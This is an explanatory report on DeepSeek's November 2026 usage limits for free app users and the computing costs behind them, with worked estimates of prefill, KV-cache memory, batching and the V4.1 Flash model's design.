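# DeepSeek's limits on free use in November 2026 and its shortage of computing power

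## What is DeepSeek, and how do people use its models?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Hangzhou, China, that offers a free chatbot. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026), people using the app and the website began to report new limits on Sunday 15 November 2026, and the notices they received gave a shortage of computing power as the reason. This drew attention because DeepSeek did not appear short of resources. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) noted that one of its models had just ranked first worldwide on OpenRouter, a platform where software developers can use many companies' models, and that investors had reportedly put 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) into the company in October.

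### From a hedge fund to V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer programs to decide what to buy and sell. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied engineering at Zhejiang University and set up the fund with two classmates. In 2021 he began buying Nvidia chips in bulk for an AI project, reportedly getting 10,000 of the A100 type before the United States restricted their sale to China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research group for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can, and that July it turned the group into a separate company, DeepSeek. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, DeepSeek still describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality".

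High-Flyer, the hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, paid for everything for almost three years. DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding only in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). With the hedge fund's support, DeepSeek had less need than most companies to earn money from a chatbot, which is probably part of the reason the app still had no paid plan in November 2026.

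The company has released dozens of models. These are the ones that matter here:

- R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and made DeepSeek famous. It is a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and DeepSeek (2025) put its performance on a par with o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's shares lost about a sixth of their value in a day.
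- V4 came out as a preview on 24 April 2026, in two sizes. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and V4 Flash has 284 billion. The finished versions followed on 31 July (Flash) and 13 August (Pro).
- V4.1 Flash came out on 10 September 2026, with 552 billion parameters and the ability to take in images as well as text. DeepSeek (2026) reported that it beat the larger V4 Pro, at a lower price.

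DeepSeek originally planned to replace V4 Pro entirely with V4.1 Flash, sending every request for V4 Pro to the new model from 14 September. It dropped the plan "in response to user demand", according to its *Change Log* (2026), and kept V4 Pro available to developers. On 17 October it released an improved V4.1 Flash to paying developers and on the app and website at the same time. When the limits began, free users were therefore using the same model as paying developers, not an older one that was cheaper to run.

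### Tokens, context, training and chips

Language models process text as tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. DeepSeek estimates roughly 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character. The question "What's the highest mountain in the world?" has 41 characters including spaces, or about 12 tokens.

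That question is DeepSeek's own example in DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation*, a guide for developers, and it serves to explain context as well. Suppose the user goes on to ask "How tall is it?" The model keeps no memory of the first exchange, and neither does the server that handles developers' requests. The developer's program has to send the first question and the first answer again together with the new question, because otherwise nothing shows what "it" refers to. All the text that the model must take into account for its next answer is the context. (In the app the user never sees this happen, since DeepSeek's own software puts the context together.)

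Input is what goes into the model and output is what comes out. If the first answer about the mountain was 50 tokens long, the input for the second request is roughly 67 tokens, of which the user has just typed five. The output is only the new answer. DeepSeek charges developers for both, with a higher price per token for output. The V4 models accept a context of up to 1 million tokens, which by DeepSeek's rule of thumb is about 3.3 million English characters, or roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

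Training means setting a model's parameters, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. For the V4 Flash of 31 July, DeepSeek kept the design and size of the April preview and redid only the last stage of training, which changed the parameters' values but not their number. In DeepSeek's own tests, the result was far better at agent tasks than even the preview of V4 Pro. Translating a letter for a user is inference, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. DeepSeek pays for training once per version, however many people use it, while every request adds to the cost of inference.

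Both kinds of work need AI chips, which are processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Examples include the Nvidia A100s that Liang bought and the Ascend processors made by the Chinese company Huawei. A chip can't be used to answer users' questions while it is training the next model, so a company with too few chips has to choose which work to prioritize.

An agent is a program that completes a task by calling a model many times and using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. Many people in China use an agent called WorkBuddy, an office assistant from the Chinese internet company Tencent and an official partner of DeepSeek. If a user gives such an agent a folder of receipts and asks for an expense report, it would have the model plan the steps, open the files, read the amounts, fill in the table and check the totals. Each step requires at least one new request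 to the model, so one instruction from the user can lead to dozens of requests. Each new request also includes much of the earlier text as context.

### What DeepSeek publishes

DeepSeek gives its models away as open weights, which means it publishes their parameters (also called weights) so that others can run the models on their own machines. In May 2026 its Hugging Face page listed 87 models, including V4 Pro and V4 Flash. The release note for V4.1 Flash links to that model's weights on Hugging Face, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with that open-source program, lists both the September and October versions as downloads.

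The licence is the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's release note for R1 lists it for both the code and the models. DeepSeek (2026) applies it to the weights of V4 Flash and the accompanying files. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports the same terms for V4.1 Flash. Other companies use this freedom. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for instance, has published its own version of V4 Flash, also under the MIT licence, that stores the parameters in a more compact format.

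DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but not the text it trained them on. Outsiders can therefore run and alter the models, but could not rebuild them from scratch. The app is not open either.

### Three ways to reach a model

Most people encounter DeepSeek through its free app or website. They type a question, and DeepSeek's machines run the inference at the company's expense. DeepSeek offers them no subscription, and 冀 (2026) points out in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* that every round of conversation uses computing power and brings in no revenue. The app also searches the web, reads files and links, handles speech, and screens inputs and outputs, all at DeepSeek's expense.

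Developers use the API, the interface through which their software sends requests to the model. The model again runs on DeepSeek's machines, but the developer pays. For example, someone who runs a translation website tops up a balance with DeepSeek and sends DeepSeek each customer's text. DeepSeek then deducts the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. In early September 2026, the API's limits were 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4 Flash and 500 for V4 Pro. 冀 explains that these are separate from the limits that free users met in November.

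On 13 November, two days before the first reports of the limits, DeepSeek made the app's web search, file reading and other functions available to developers through its API. It also published the code of a demonstration chat program that can import a user's DeepSeek conversations. A person with some technical skill could now rebuild much of the free app using the paid API. For most people this is hardly a substitute, since they would have to set up the software themselves and monitor a bill that grows with every message.

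The third way is to use a copy of a model that DeepSeek doesn't run. Because the weights are open, another company can run the model on its own machines and sell access or offer it as a trial, as NVIDIA (2026) does with V4 Flash. The user pays that company, if anyone, and DeepSeek receives no fee. Individuals can in principle run the models at home, but the models are very large. V4.1 Flash would take up about 276 gigabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter, the format that vLLM gives for the main part of the model. That is many times what an ordinary laptop has. The sample command in DeepSeek's instructions for the smaller V4 Flash spreads it over four AI chips. The release note for V4.1 Flash invites anyone planning a deployment with 2,000 AI chips to get in touch.

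It can be hard to tell whose computers are running a DeepSeek model. OpenRouter, for example, passes a developer's request to a company that hosts the model, which may be DeepSeek or another company. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026), office agents usually run on copies of the open weights at cloud companies, but when those copies reach capacity, the cloud companies tend to send the extra requests to DeepSeek's own API.

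An outage on 15 October 2026 fits this account. DeepSeek's website, app and API failed for nearly five hours, and WorkBuddy, Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao and OpenRouter also lost service. If these services had relied only on copies elsewhere, they should have kept running. The outage doesn't show how much of their traffic normally goes to DeepSeek, and 东方财富网 gives no figure for the overflow. But some people who use a DeepSeek model through another company's product do end up on DeepSeek's machines, as paid API traffic, which adds to the load on a company that also serves free users.

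## What did DeepSeek limit in November 2026?

DeepSeek restricted only its free app and website. IT之家's *算力承压* (2026), an early report from a technology news site whose English name is IT Home, lists three limits:

- Users could no longer continue a long conversation after more than seven days without activity. Those who tried saw the notice "Insufficient computing power; long conversations inactive for over 7 days are no longer supported."
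- A single text input could be no longer than about 40,000 characters.
- Each user had a daily quota. Anyone who used it up saw the notice "Because servers are busy, the usage quota has reached its limit."

These notices were in Chinese, and DeepSeek published no rules with them. Outsiders know about the limits from users' screenshots and from journalists who tried the app, and the details don't always agree.

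### How the limits worked

According to *DeepSeek开始限额了* (施言, 2026), most users affected by the block on old conversations could still open and read them but could not send new messages. The block didn't delete anything, and in the pop-up, DeepSeek suggested exporting the history for use in other apps. Some people wanted to start a new conversation from a summary of the old one, but they couldn't send the request for a summary.

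Some users lost access to conversations after 72 hours instead of seven days, and DeepSeek has not explained why. It also never defined a "long" conversation. On 17 November, 施言's newsroom tried one of its own conversations, from January 2025, and it still worked. Perhaps that conversation was too short to count as long, or someone had used it within the past week, or the block had not yet reached that account. 施言 doesn't give the conversation's length or the date of the last message before the test.

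TechNode puts the cap on a single input at about 40,000 Chinese characters. By DeepSeek's rule of thumb of 0.6 tokens per Chinese character, that is about 24,000 tokens, or just over 2% of the million tokens the V4 models can take in. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek被曝收紧App及网页端额度* (2026) reports that only some users had this cap.

The allowance was smaller for uploaded files. *DeepSeek长对话受限，网友喊话梁文锋* (毕伟豪, 2026) describes a test with the 430-page share prospectus of the American AI company Anthropic. According to the notice, DeepSeek could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens, again because of insufficient computing power, but it read only 10 pages. The token limit probably explains the difference, since 10,000 tokens are about 33,000 English characters, or roughly ten dense pages of a prospectus.

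According to the same report, a notice told users that they had reached the maximum number of messages and should start a new conversation. A conversation could therefore end even if its user returned to it every day.

The daily quota is the hardest of the limits to determine, and nobody outside DeepSeek has published the number. Yicai Global cites users who ran out in less than two hours. 爱范儿's *告别“服务器繁忙”与长对话限制* (2026), a guide to getting around the limits, describes the quota as a cap on the total number of exchanges per day, which resets the next day. If that is right, the quota doesn't last a fixed amount of time, and someone who sends short messages in quick succession would run out sooner.

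DeepSeek had prepared the quota in advance, though the word "busy" in the notice could suggest a passing overload. On 14 November, a day before the first complaints, IT之家's *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026) reported that developers had found a complete system for managing quotas in the code of DeepSeek's website. The system kept a separate quota for each model and checked every five minutes how much the user had left. The code also referred to a "Coding Plan", which set off speculation about a paid subscription. On 16 November, while users were posting screenshots of the "busy" notice, DeepSeek's status page showed all services running normally, as 凤凰网科技 noted. The servers may well have been near capacity, but a user who had hit the quota had to wait until the next day even if the load dropped an hour later.

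### When the limits began, and what DeepSeek said about them

Accounts of the starting date differ by a day. TechNode dates the first reports to Sunday 15 November, and IT之家 and 毕伟豪 both wrote on the 16th that the reports had begun the day before. 东方财富网, 凤凰网科技 and 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026) all give 16 November.

The 15th is the better date for the start. The later date probably reflects when the news spread. *DeepSeek“限额”？* (胡含嫣 and 范佳来, 2026) reports that the subject reached the trending list of Weibo, a Chinese social network, on the 16th. DeepSeek may also have extended the limits in stages. 施言 describes blocked conversations from the 15th onwards and says that by the 17th complaints were concentrated on the input cap and the daily quota. However, IT之家 had already listed all three limits before noon on the 16th.

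DeepSeek said it blocked old conversations because it lacked computing power, and set the quota because its servers were busy. It did not issue a general policy, say how large the quota was, explain who fell under the 72-hour version, or give a date for easing the limits. Claims about its motives, including the common one that it was moving capacity from free users to paying customers, are therefore inferences.

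The app's limits did not apply to the API, which kept its own rules. They also did not apply to people who used a DeepSeek model through another company's product, though that company could set its own limits.

On 23 November, 霞光AI实验室's *免费AI的好日子，到头了？* (2026) still described the same restrictions: seven days, about 40,000 characters and a daily quota. By early December, there were no reports that DeepSeek had lifted or eased them.

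### Was this the first limit on free users?

The business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 said in a headline that this was the first time DeepSeek had restricted free users, but qualified the claim a few paragraphs into the article, which 东方财富网 republished. In May 2026 DeepSeek had announced that it would limit how many times free users could repeat a request within a short period and stop them from uploading files in expert mode. DeepSeek had added expert mode to its website on 8 April, along with quick mode. Quick mode was mainly for everyday conversation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek feature update sparks anticipation for V4 model* (2026).

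According to 21世纪经济报道, the May restrictions were different in kind because they targeted people who connected the free service to automated programs on their own computers, and so got for free what developers pay for through the API. This explanation fits the restriction on repeated requests, since a program can resend a question hundreds of times an hour and a person rarely would. It fits the ban on uploads less well, because a student who wanted expert mode to read a PDF also lost that function.

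There are other signs of earlier limits. IT之家 and Yicai Global both write that DeepSeek reduced the maximum length of an input to about 40,000 characters, which implies that there was already a higher maximum, though neither gives it. In June, *收费才是DeepSeek的“成人礼”*, a commentary by 彦飞 (2026), described fundraising and throttling users as stopgaps that could not solve DeepSeek's problems for long. DeepSeek had also restricted paying developers in February 2025, when it stopped accepting new payments into API accounts because its servers were short of capacity.

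So the headline's claim is wrong as worded. But the daily quota on ordinary conversation does seem to have been new in November, since none of these accounts mentions an earlier one. DeepSeek had announced the May restrictions, whereas users found out about the November limits by running into them.

### Who ran into the limits?

Someone who asks DeepSeek about ten questions a day would hardly notice the change, according to 差评's *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026), a commentary that largely takes DeepSeek's side. Short questions stay far below the input cap, and someone who starts a new conversation for each question has no old conversation to lose.

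The users who lost the most had built something up in a single conversation. Many used DeepSeek for interactive fiction, role-play or companionship, and kept each story in its own window. 毕伟豪 points out that they often have several stories going at once. A user could therefore use DeepSeek every day and still leave one story untouched for more than a week.

差评 describes novelists who had built up 400,000 to 500,000 characters of text and character notes in a conversation, took a few days off and came back to find it closed. Copying a 500,000-character manuscript into a new conversation takes 13 messages at the limit of 40,000 characters per input, and presumably they all count towards the daily quota. If the new conversation then goes unused for a week, the author has to copy everything again.

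A student revising a thesis who returns to the same conversation every day avoids the seven-day block but may use up the quota mid-afternoon, while one who waits two weeks for a supervisor's comments is likely to find the conversation blocked. The thesis itself is usually safe on the student's own computer, but it is hard to recover everything the student has told the model along the way, such as which phrases to avoid and which paragraphs are finished. 差评 mentions similar trouble for people who had kept medical case data, reading for postgraduate entrance exams or business templates in their conversations.

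The input cap affects work with long documents and code even on the first day. An employee of a Shanghai start-up that makes agents told 21世纪经济报道 that everyday office jobs, including translating a report, checking a complete set of code and converting files, would no longer be possible in an ordinary conversation. That seems too strong, since a 20-page report in Chinese might have 15,000 characters, well under the cap of 40,000. The claim is more convincing for code. At 40 characters a line, the cap allows about 1,000 lines, and many programs are far longer. The user can paste such a program in parts, but the model then has to look for errors before it has seen the whole program.

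Exporting a conversation was only a partial remedy. 施言 describes a Reddit user who downloaded their history from DeepSeek and asked ChatGPT to help split it into smaller files. The history was too long for the new service to accept at once, so the user had other models condense it piece by piece. DeepSeek's own demonstration chat program can import old conversations, but this replaces any already stored there. On the day it published that program, DeepSeek also released an experimental add-on that imports old conversations into DeepSeek Harness, its software for working with agents. This was two days before the first complaints, which suggests that DeepSeek expected people to need a way to move their conversations elsewhere, although it has not said so.

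### How users reacted

Complaints filled the comments under DeepSeek's social media posts and its app store reviews. Role-players were the most upset. One compared the interruption to a break-up, and another wrote that even being cheated on had not hurt as much. 差评 reproduces a report that someone called a government hotline and threatened self-harm if DeepSeek did not restore the service, and that police officers then visited the caller.

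By 差评's count, users asked DeepSeek to introduce a paid membership in about one in ten of the negative reviews. 冀 quotes similar requests and adds that users also complained about the lack of clear rules, since they couldn't plan around a quota whose size they didn't know.

Other users defended the company. 差评 counted 1,042 new one-star reviews and 1,136 new five-star ones in Apple's Chinese app store during the first four days of the limits. Some of the five-star reviewers were glad to see DeepSeek rid itself of what they called useless users, and one told it to concentrate on training AGI. 差评 gives no figures for an ordinary week, so it is unclear how many of these reviews were about the limits. The reviewers are also a tiny share of DeepSeek's users, who numbered about 130 million a month in October, according to IT之家. Nobody has published an estimate of how many users saw one of the notices.

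Some opponents of a reversal wrote that DeepSeek had never presented the app as a product for role-play or companionship, and that charging for it would not by itself produce the missing computing power.

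## Why do long conversations cost so much to serve?

A language model has to take the whole conversation into account for every answer, so the same short question costs more to answer late in a long conversation than at the start of a new one. A provider can reprocess the earlier text each time, which takes computing time, or store the results of the previous round, which takes memory, and DeepSeek does some of both.

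### Prefill and decode

The model answers a message in two stages. During prefill, it processes the entire input, including the earlier conversation. All of this text already exists, so the chips can work on thousands of tokens at once. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In the earlier example about the highest mountain, prefill for the second question covers about 67 tokens, and decode then produces the height token by token.

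In both stages, tokens pass through a stack of layers, 40 of them in V4.1 Flash. The model has 552 billion parameters, but according to DeepSeek's technical report on the model, it uses only 8 billion per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. Prefill uses fewer parameters because most input tokens go through only the first half of the layers.

Each parameter in use requires about two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose a user pastes in 40,000 Chinese characters, the most the November cap allowed, or about 24,000 tokens. Prefill then takes about 384 trillion operations (24,000 × 8 billion × 2). An answer of 500 tokens, or about 830 Chinese characters, takes 16 trillion. Processing the input therefore requires 24 times as much arithmetic as writing the answer. In a short chat, by contrast, most of the arithmetic goes into the answer.

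### Why store keys and values?

Attention is the part of a layer through which earlier text affects the current token. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It then does the following:

1. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of an earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is a score for that earlier token.
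2. It repeats this for the other earlier tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It takes the average of all the values, using these weights.

When a well-trained model processes "it" in "How tall is it?", some of its layers give the tokens for "Everest" a large weight. Those tokens' values then make up much of the average, so the model can produce the height of the right mountain.

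A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it. They stay the same however the conversation continues, so the model can compute them once and keep them. The stored keys and values are the KV cache. (There is no reason to store queries, because the model uses each one only while it is processing that token.)

Without a KV cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every token it writes. A 500-token answer to a 24,000-token input would then require processing about 12 million tokens instead of 24,500. Keeping the cache between messages also saves computation. If each round of a conversation adds 500 tokens, a model that starts from scratch every time will have processed 637,500 tokens after 50 rounds, compared with 25,000 for one that keeps its cache.

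The cache is only useful up to the first point where the new text differs from the old. If a user edits the opening message, the keys and values of everything after it change too, and the model has to recompute them. *Context Caching*, DeepSeek's guide for developers, gives a related example in which a developer sends the same financial report three times, each with a different question. The first two requests get no benefit from the cache. After the second, the system detects that both began with the same report and stores that part separately, so the third request can reuse it.

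Even with the cache, a model using ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 24,000 tokens needs about 288 million comparisons for each set of queries in each layer, and a text twice as long needs four times as many. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls this a "prohibitive bottleneck" for very long contexts.

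In DeepSeek's recent models, the arithmetic needed to write each token grows little as a conversation gets longer, because the model chooses a limited number of stored entries for each token to use. According to DeepSeek, writing one token with V4.1 Flash takes only a quarter more arithmetic in a context of a million tokens than in one of about 4,000. Long conversations are still expensive to serve, mainly because of the prefill and the memory for the cache.

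### How large is the cache?

In ordinary attention, the size of the KV cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer. Several heads often share the same keys and values, so the formula counts only the sets that the model stores. The head dimension is how many numbers one key contains.

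*DeepSeek-V4* describes a common configuration with eight key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number. With ordinary attention in this configuration, a model with 43 layers, as V4 Flash has, would need 2 × 43 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 176,128 bytes per token, or 4.2 gigabytes for one user's 24,000-token conversation.

V4 Flash changes nearly every factor in the formula. It stores one list of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value for all the heads, which removes the 2 and leaves effectively one key-value head. It stores most of these numbers in one byte instead of two. In about half of the layers, it also combines the entries of every four neighbouring tokens into one, so the 24,000-token text shrinks to 6,000 entries per layer. For each new token, it picks out the 512 entries that seem most relevant. Most of the other layers combine every 128 tokens into one entry, which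 leaves 187 entries per layer, and use all of them. The most recent 128 tokens also remain available uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

The cache size can be calculated from these settings. Each entry takes 576 bytes, because the model stores 64 of its 512 numbers at two bytes each for accuracy and the rest at one. In the layers that combine four tokens, each entry also has a 64-byte index, which the model uses to choose the relevant entries. Each token therefore takes 160 bytes in each of these layers and 4.5 bytes in each layer that combines 128 tokens. Over the 41 layers that use compression, the total is about 3,400 bytes per token, or 2% of the 176,128 bytes for ordinary attention. DeepSeek also gives 2% for a context of a million tokens.

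V4.1 Flash, the model free users had in November, needs only 890 bytes per token because most of its layers reuse another layer's entries and it stores the numbers more compactly.

| | Bytes per token | 24,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 43 layers | 176,128 | 4.2 GB | 176 GB |
| V4 Flash | about 3,400 | 82 MB | 3.4 GB |
| V4.1 Flash | 890 | 21 MB | 0.9 GB |

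The developers of the inference program vLLM made a similar calculation for a model with 61 layers, the same number as V4 Pro. At two bytes per number, a million tokens take up 9.62 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte), and storing the numbers more compactly roughly halves this. A model with as many layers but built like DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 would need 83.9 gibibytes.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that the model can access older text only in compressed form. Some details may get lost, which matters most in a long conversation, where nearly all the text is older.

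### How many conversations fit on one chip?

The chips' memory also has to hold the model's parameters. Those of V4.1 Flash take up 276 gigabytes, which is too much for a single chip. If a server spreads them evenly across eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H100, they fill about 35 gigabytes per chip. If each chip also needs 5 gigabytes for intermediate results, it has 40 left for KV caches.

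A 24,000-token conversation takes up 21 megabytes of memory, plus nearly 3 for the recent tokens, which are stored uncompressed. One chip can hold about 1,700 such conversations, but would have room for nine with ordinary attention.

This is only a rough estimate. DeepSeek's chips may have more or less memory, and the estimate covers only how many conversations fit in it, not how many people a chip can serve at an acceptable speed. But it shows that a conversation of 40,000 characters takes up little of a modern chip's memory and is far shorter than the model could handle. The novelists who kept 500,000 characters in one conversation used 300,000 tokens, which take about 270 megabytes, so roughly 150 such conversations fit on the chip. At the full million tokens, 45 fit.

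### How batching spreads the cost

The number of conversations on a chip matters because of how decode uses memory. To write one token, the chips have to fetch all the parameters in use from memory. For V4.1 Flash, that is 16 billion, or about 8 gigabytes. Fetching them takes far longer than the arithmetic for one token, so chips serving a single user would spend most of their time waiting for data.

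Providers therefore process many conversations together, which is called batching. At each step, the chips fetch the parameters and use them to write the next token of every conversation in the batch. Serving 1,000 conversations separately would require fetching 8,000 gigabytes to write one token in each. Serving them together requires fetching at most the whole model, which is 276 gigabytes, even though different tokens use different parameters. This reduces the amount of data fetched by a factor of about 29.

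However, every conversation in the batch needs its KV cache in chip memory while the model writes the answer. Longer conversations leave room for fewer others, so fewer users share the cost of each step. A long conversation can therefore be expensive during decode even though it adds little arithmetic. In the example above, one conversation of a million tokens takes up as much memory as 37 conversations of 24,000 tokens.

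Filling all the memory with conversations would slow everyone's answers, because each additional conversation makes every step take a little longer. DeepSeek runs prefill and decode as separate services, so it can add machines to either one independently, and it can run short of capacity in just one of them. In its app notices, DeepSeek blamed "insufficient computing power" without specifying which stage was short.

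### What happens to an idle conversation?

DeepSeek stores caches in three places. The memory on the AI chips is the fastest and scarcest, and holds the caches of conversations the model is currently answering. The server's ordinary memory is larger and slower. Solid-state drives (SSDs), the kind of disk found in most laptops, are slower still but much cheaper per gigabyte.

When the model finishes an answer, the server can keep the cache on an SSD instead of the chip until the user replies. The server then loads it back, and the model has to process only the new message and a short stretch of text before it. At 5 gigabytes a second, an SSD delivers the 21 megabytes of the example conversation in about 4 milliseconds.

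Storing caches on disk is only practical because DeepSeek's caches are small. When DeepSeek introduced disk storage for its API in August 2024, it credited the compact cache of its V2 model with making this possible and wrote that it appeared to be the first large provider to use disks this way at scale (DeepSeek, 2024). Developers pay less for input tokens whose cache is already stored.

DeepSeek usually clears unused caches within a few hours to a few days, according to its guide for developers. According to the technical report on V4.1 Flash, most of the cache stays in long-term storage, mainly on SSDs, for at least 72 hours. The uncompressed recent tokens stay in ordinary memory for only a few minutes, since users rarely need them later and the model can approximately rebuild them from the last 128 tokens. With V4, DeepSeek had kept both parts on SSDs, and the recent tokens took up nearly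 half the space.

Three days is a long time by industry standards. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* lists a lifetime of five minutes, renewed with each use, for caches that developers set up deliberately. Google's *Context caching* lists a default of one hour, which developers can change, and they pay for the storage. These figures are not directly comparable with DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek creates its caches automatically, but they suggest that few providers would still have a cache ready for a user who returns after a week.

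The text of a conversation remains after its cache is deleted. If the user then sends a new message, the model has to run prefill on everything from the first word. The user might notice only a longer wait, but DeepSeek has to do much more computation. If a novelist returns to the 300,000-token conversation and types 50 tokens, the model has to process more than a thousand times as many tokens as it would with the cache.

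### Did DeepSeek want to reclaim idle caches?

On 16 November, 南方都市报 wrote that the block on old conversations was meant to reclaim the scarce chip memory occupied by the KV cache of idle conversations and give priority to active users. The newspaper attributed this explanation to unnamed analysis, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

DeepSeek's own documents don't support this explanation as stated. A conversation that nobody has used for seven days shouldn't be in chip memory. Its cache would have been on an SSD, and DeepSeek would probably have deleted it by then. DeepSeek also doesn't need to block a conversation to delete its cache, since the model can always rebuild the cache from the text.

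The explanation could still be partly right if the scarce resource is space on SSDs, which DeepSeek lists among its bottlenecks. But idle chats are unlikely to be the main use of that space. If each of the app's roughly 130 million monthly users left one conversation of 24,000 tokens idle, which is surely far more than the true average, the caches would take up about 2.8 petabytes. That would fit on fewer than 100 drives of 30 terabytes each.

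The Shanghai start-up employee who spoke to 21世纪经济报道 said instead that the block makes users less likely to revive old conversations, so the model has to process long contexts less often. This explanation fits the mechanism better. If this is right, DeepSeek avoids repeating the prefill for old conversations whose cache is gone.

The 72-hour version of the block adds some support, because some users lost access to their conversations after exactly the period for which DeepSeek guarantees to keep a cache. After that, reopening a conversation may require a full prefill. The match could be a coincidence, since three days is a natural period to choose and DeepSeek has not said whether the app follows the API's storage rules. The seven-day version doesn't match any published storage period, though it is long enough for most caches to have disappeared.

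How much computing power the block saves depends on how many people return to old conversations, and there are no published figures on this. If a million users a day reopened conversations of 24,000 tokens, the prefill would total 24 billion tokens a day, or 2.4% of the up to 1 trillion that DeepSeek designed its API to handle in August 2024. If the conversations were as long as the novelists', it would be 30%. The block is therefore worthwhile mainly for very long conversations, which may be why DeepSeek applied it only to "long" ones.

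Users can undo the saving by exporting a blocked conversation and pasting all of it into a new one, which causes the same prefill that DeepSeek wanted to avoid. The block helps only if people give up or start again with less text, which the input cap and the daily quota make more likely.

### What do the other limits save?

The cap of about 40,000 characters mainly reduces prefill work. Newly pasted text usually has no stored cache, so the model has to process all of it. The cap limits this to 24,000 tokens per message, while an input that filled the model's million-token context would need about 42 times as much arithmetic, not counting attention. The cap also evens out the load, because many small requests never have to wait while a server processes an enormous one. The 10,000-token limit on uploaded files, which one journalist ran into, works the same way but is stricter.

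The cap does little to limit the use of chip memory, because a user can still build a long conversation from many permitted messages. The maximum number of messages per conversation, which some users also reached, does more because it stops the cache from growing. It also limits how much text the model would have to reprocess if DeepSeek deleted the cache.

Only the daily quota reduces decoding for everyday chats. Someone who asks short questions all day in new conversations avoids the other limits, but the model still has to write every answer. If it first writes out 3,000 tokens of intermediate steps, a 500-token answer takes seven times as much decoding as it would without them.

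A quota on the number of exchanges is a crude way to limit costs. If DeepSeek's quota counts exchanges, a one-line question uses as much of it as a message with 40,000 characters of new text. A quota measured in tokens, with a discount for text whose cache is still stored, would follow DeepSeek's costs more closely. The API already charges developers this way. But a token quota would be harder to explain to app users, most of whom have never had to think about tokens.

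## Why is V4.1 Flash so cheap?

V4.1 Flash costs little to run because it uses only about 3% of its parameters to write each token and needs very little memory for earlier text. Outside peak hours, developers pay DeepSeek 0.02 yuan per million tokens of cached input and 4 yuan per million tokens of output. During working hours in China these prices double, and developers then pay more per token than they did for the previous model in June. V4.1 Flash also writes a lot, which raises the cost of a finished task.

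### A large model that does little work per token

Each of V4.1 Flash's 40 layers has an attention part and a part that processes each token separately. The second part contains nearly all the parameters and consists of 385 small networks called experts, a design known as mixture of experts. One of the experts processes every token. A router scores the other 384 for each token, and only the six with the highest scores process it.

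Given the settings in DeepSeek's technical report, each expert has about 35 million parameters (3 × 5,120 × 2,304), and the experts in all 40 layers contain 545 billion of the model's 552 billion. Only seven experts per layer process each token, and across all layers these have 10 billion parameters. Attention and the remaining parts bring the total used per token to 16 billion. If every expert processed every token, writing an answer would take about 35 times as much arithmetic.

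The idle experts still cost money, because they must stay in memory in case the next token needs them. A company with few users would have to pay for a whole server and leave most of it unused. DeepSeek has enough users to keep all the experts busy, so it benefits from this design more than a small company would.

V4.1 Flash also has a lookup table called Engram, whose 196 billion parameters are not included in the figure of 552 billion. For sequences of two to four tokens, such as a common name, the model reads a few rows from the table, which takes almost no arithmetic. The rows depend only on the text, so a server can fetch them in advance from ordinary memory and save the scarcer memory on the AI chips. According to vLLM, the table takes up 183 of the published model's 476 gibibytes.

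Another saving comes from DSpark, a small network that drafts the next five tokens. The main model checks the draft in one step and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. Since most of the time in decoding goes to fetching parameters, checking five tokens takes little longer than writing one. DeepSeek adjusts the number of tokens checked to the current load, so DSpark probably saves least when the servers are busiest.

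### The causal encoder-decoder

In an ordinary model, each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below. Every input token therefore has to pass through all the layers, even if the model later uses only that token's keys and values.

V4.1 Flash avoids about half of this work. DeepSeek calls the first 20 layers the encoder and the last 20 the decoder. The decoder takes its keys and values for older text directly from the output of layer 20, so most input tokens can stop there. Only the last 128 input tokens also go through the decoder, which needs them for its detailed view of the most recent text. DeepSeek adapted the idea from YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of a model reuses the lower half's cache.

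For an input of 24,000 tokens, an ordinary model with 40 layers has to process 960,000 combinations of token and layer. V4.1 Flash processes 482,560, because all 24,000 tokens pass through 20 of the layers but only 128 pass through the other 20. Output tokens still pass through all 40 layers, so the design suits agents, which read far more than they write.

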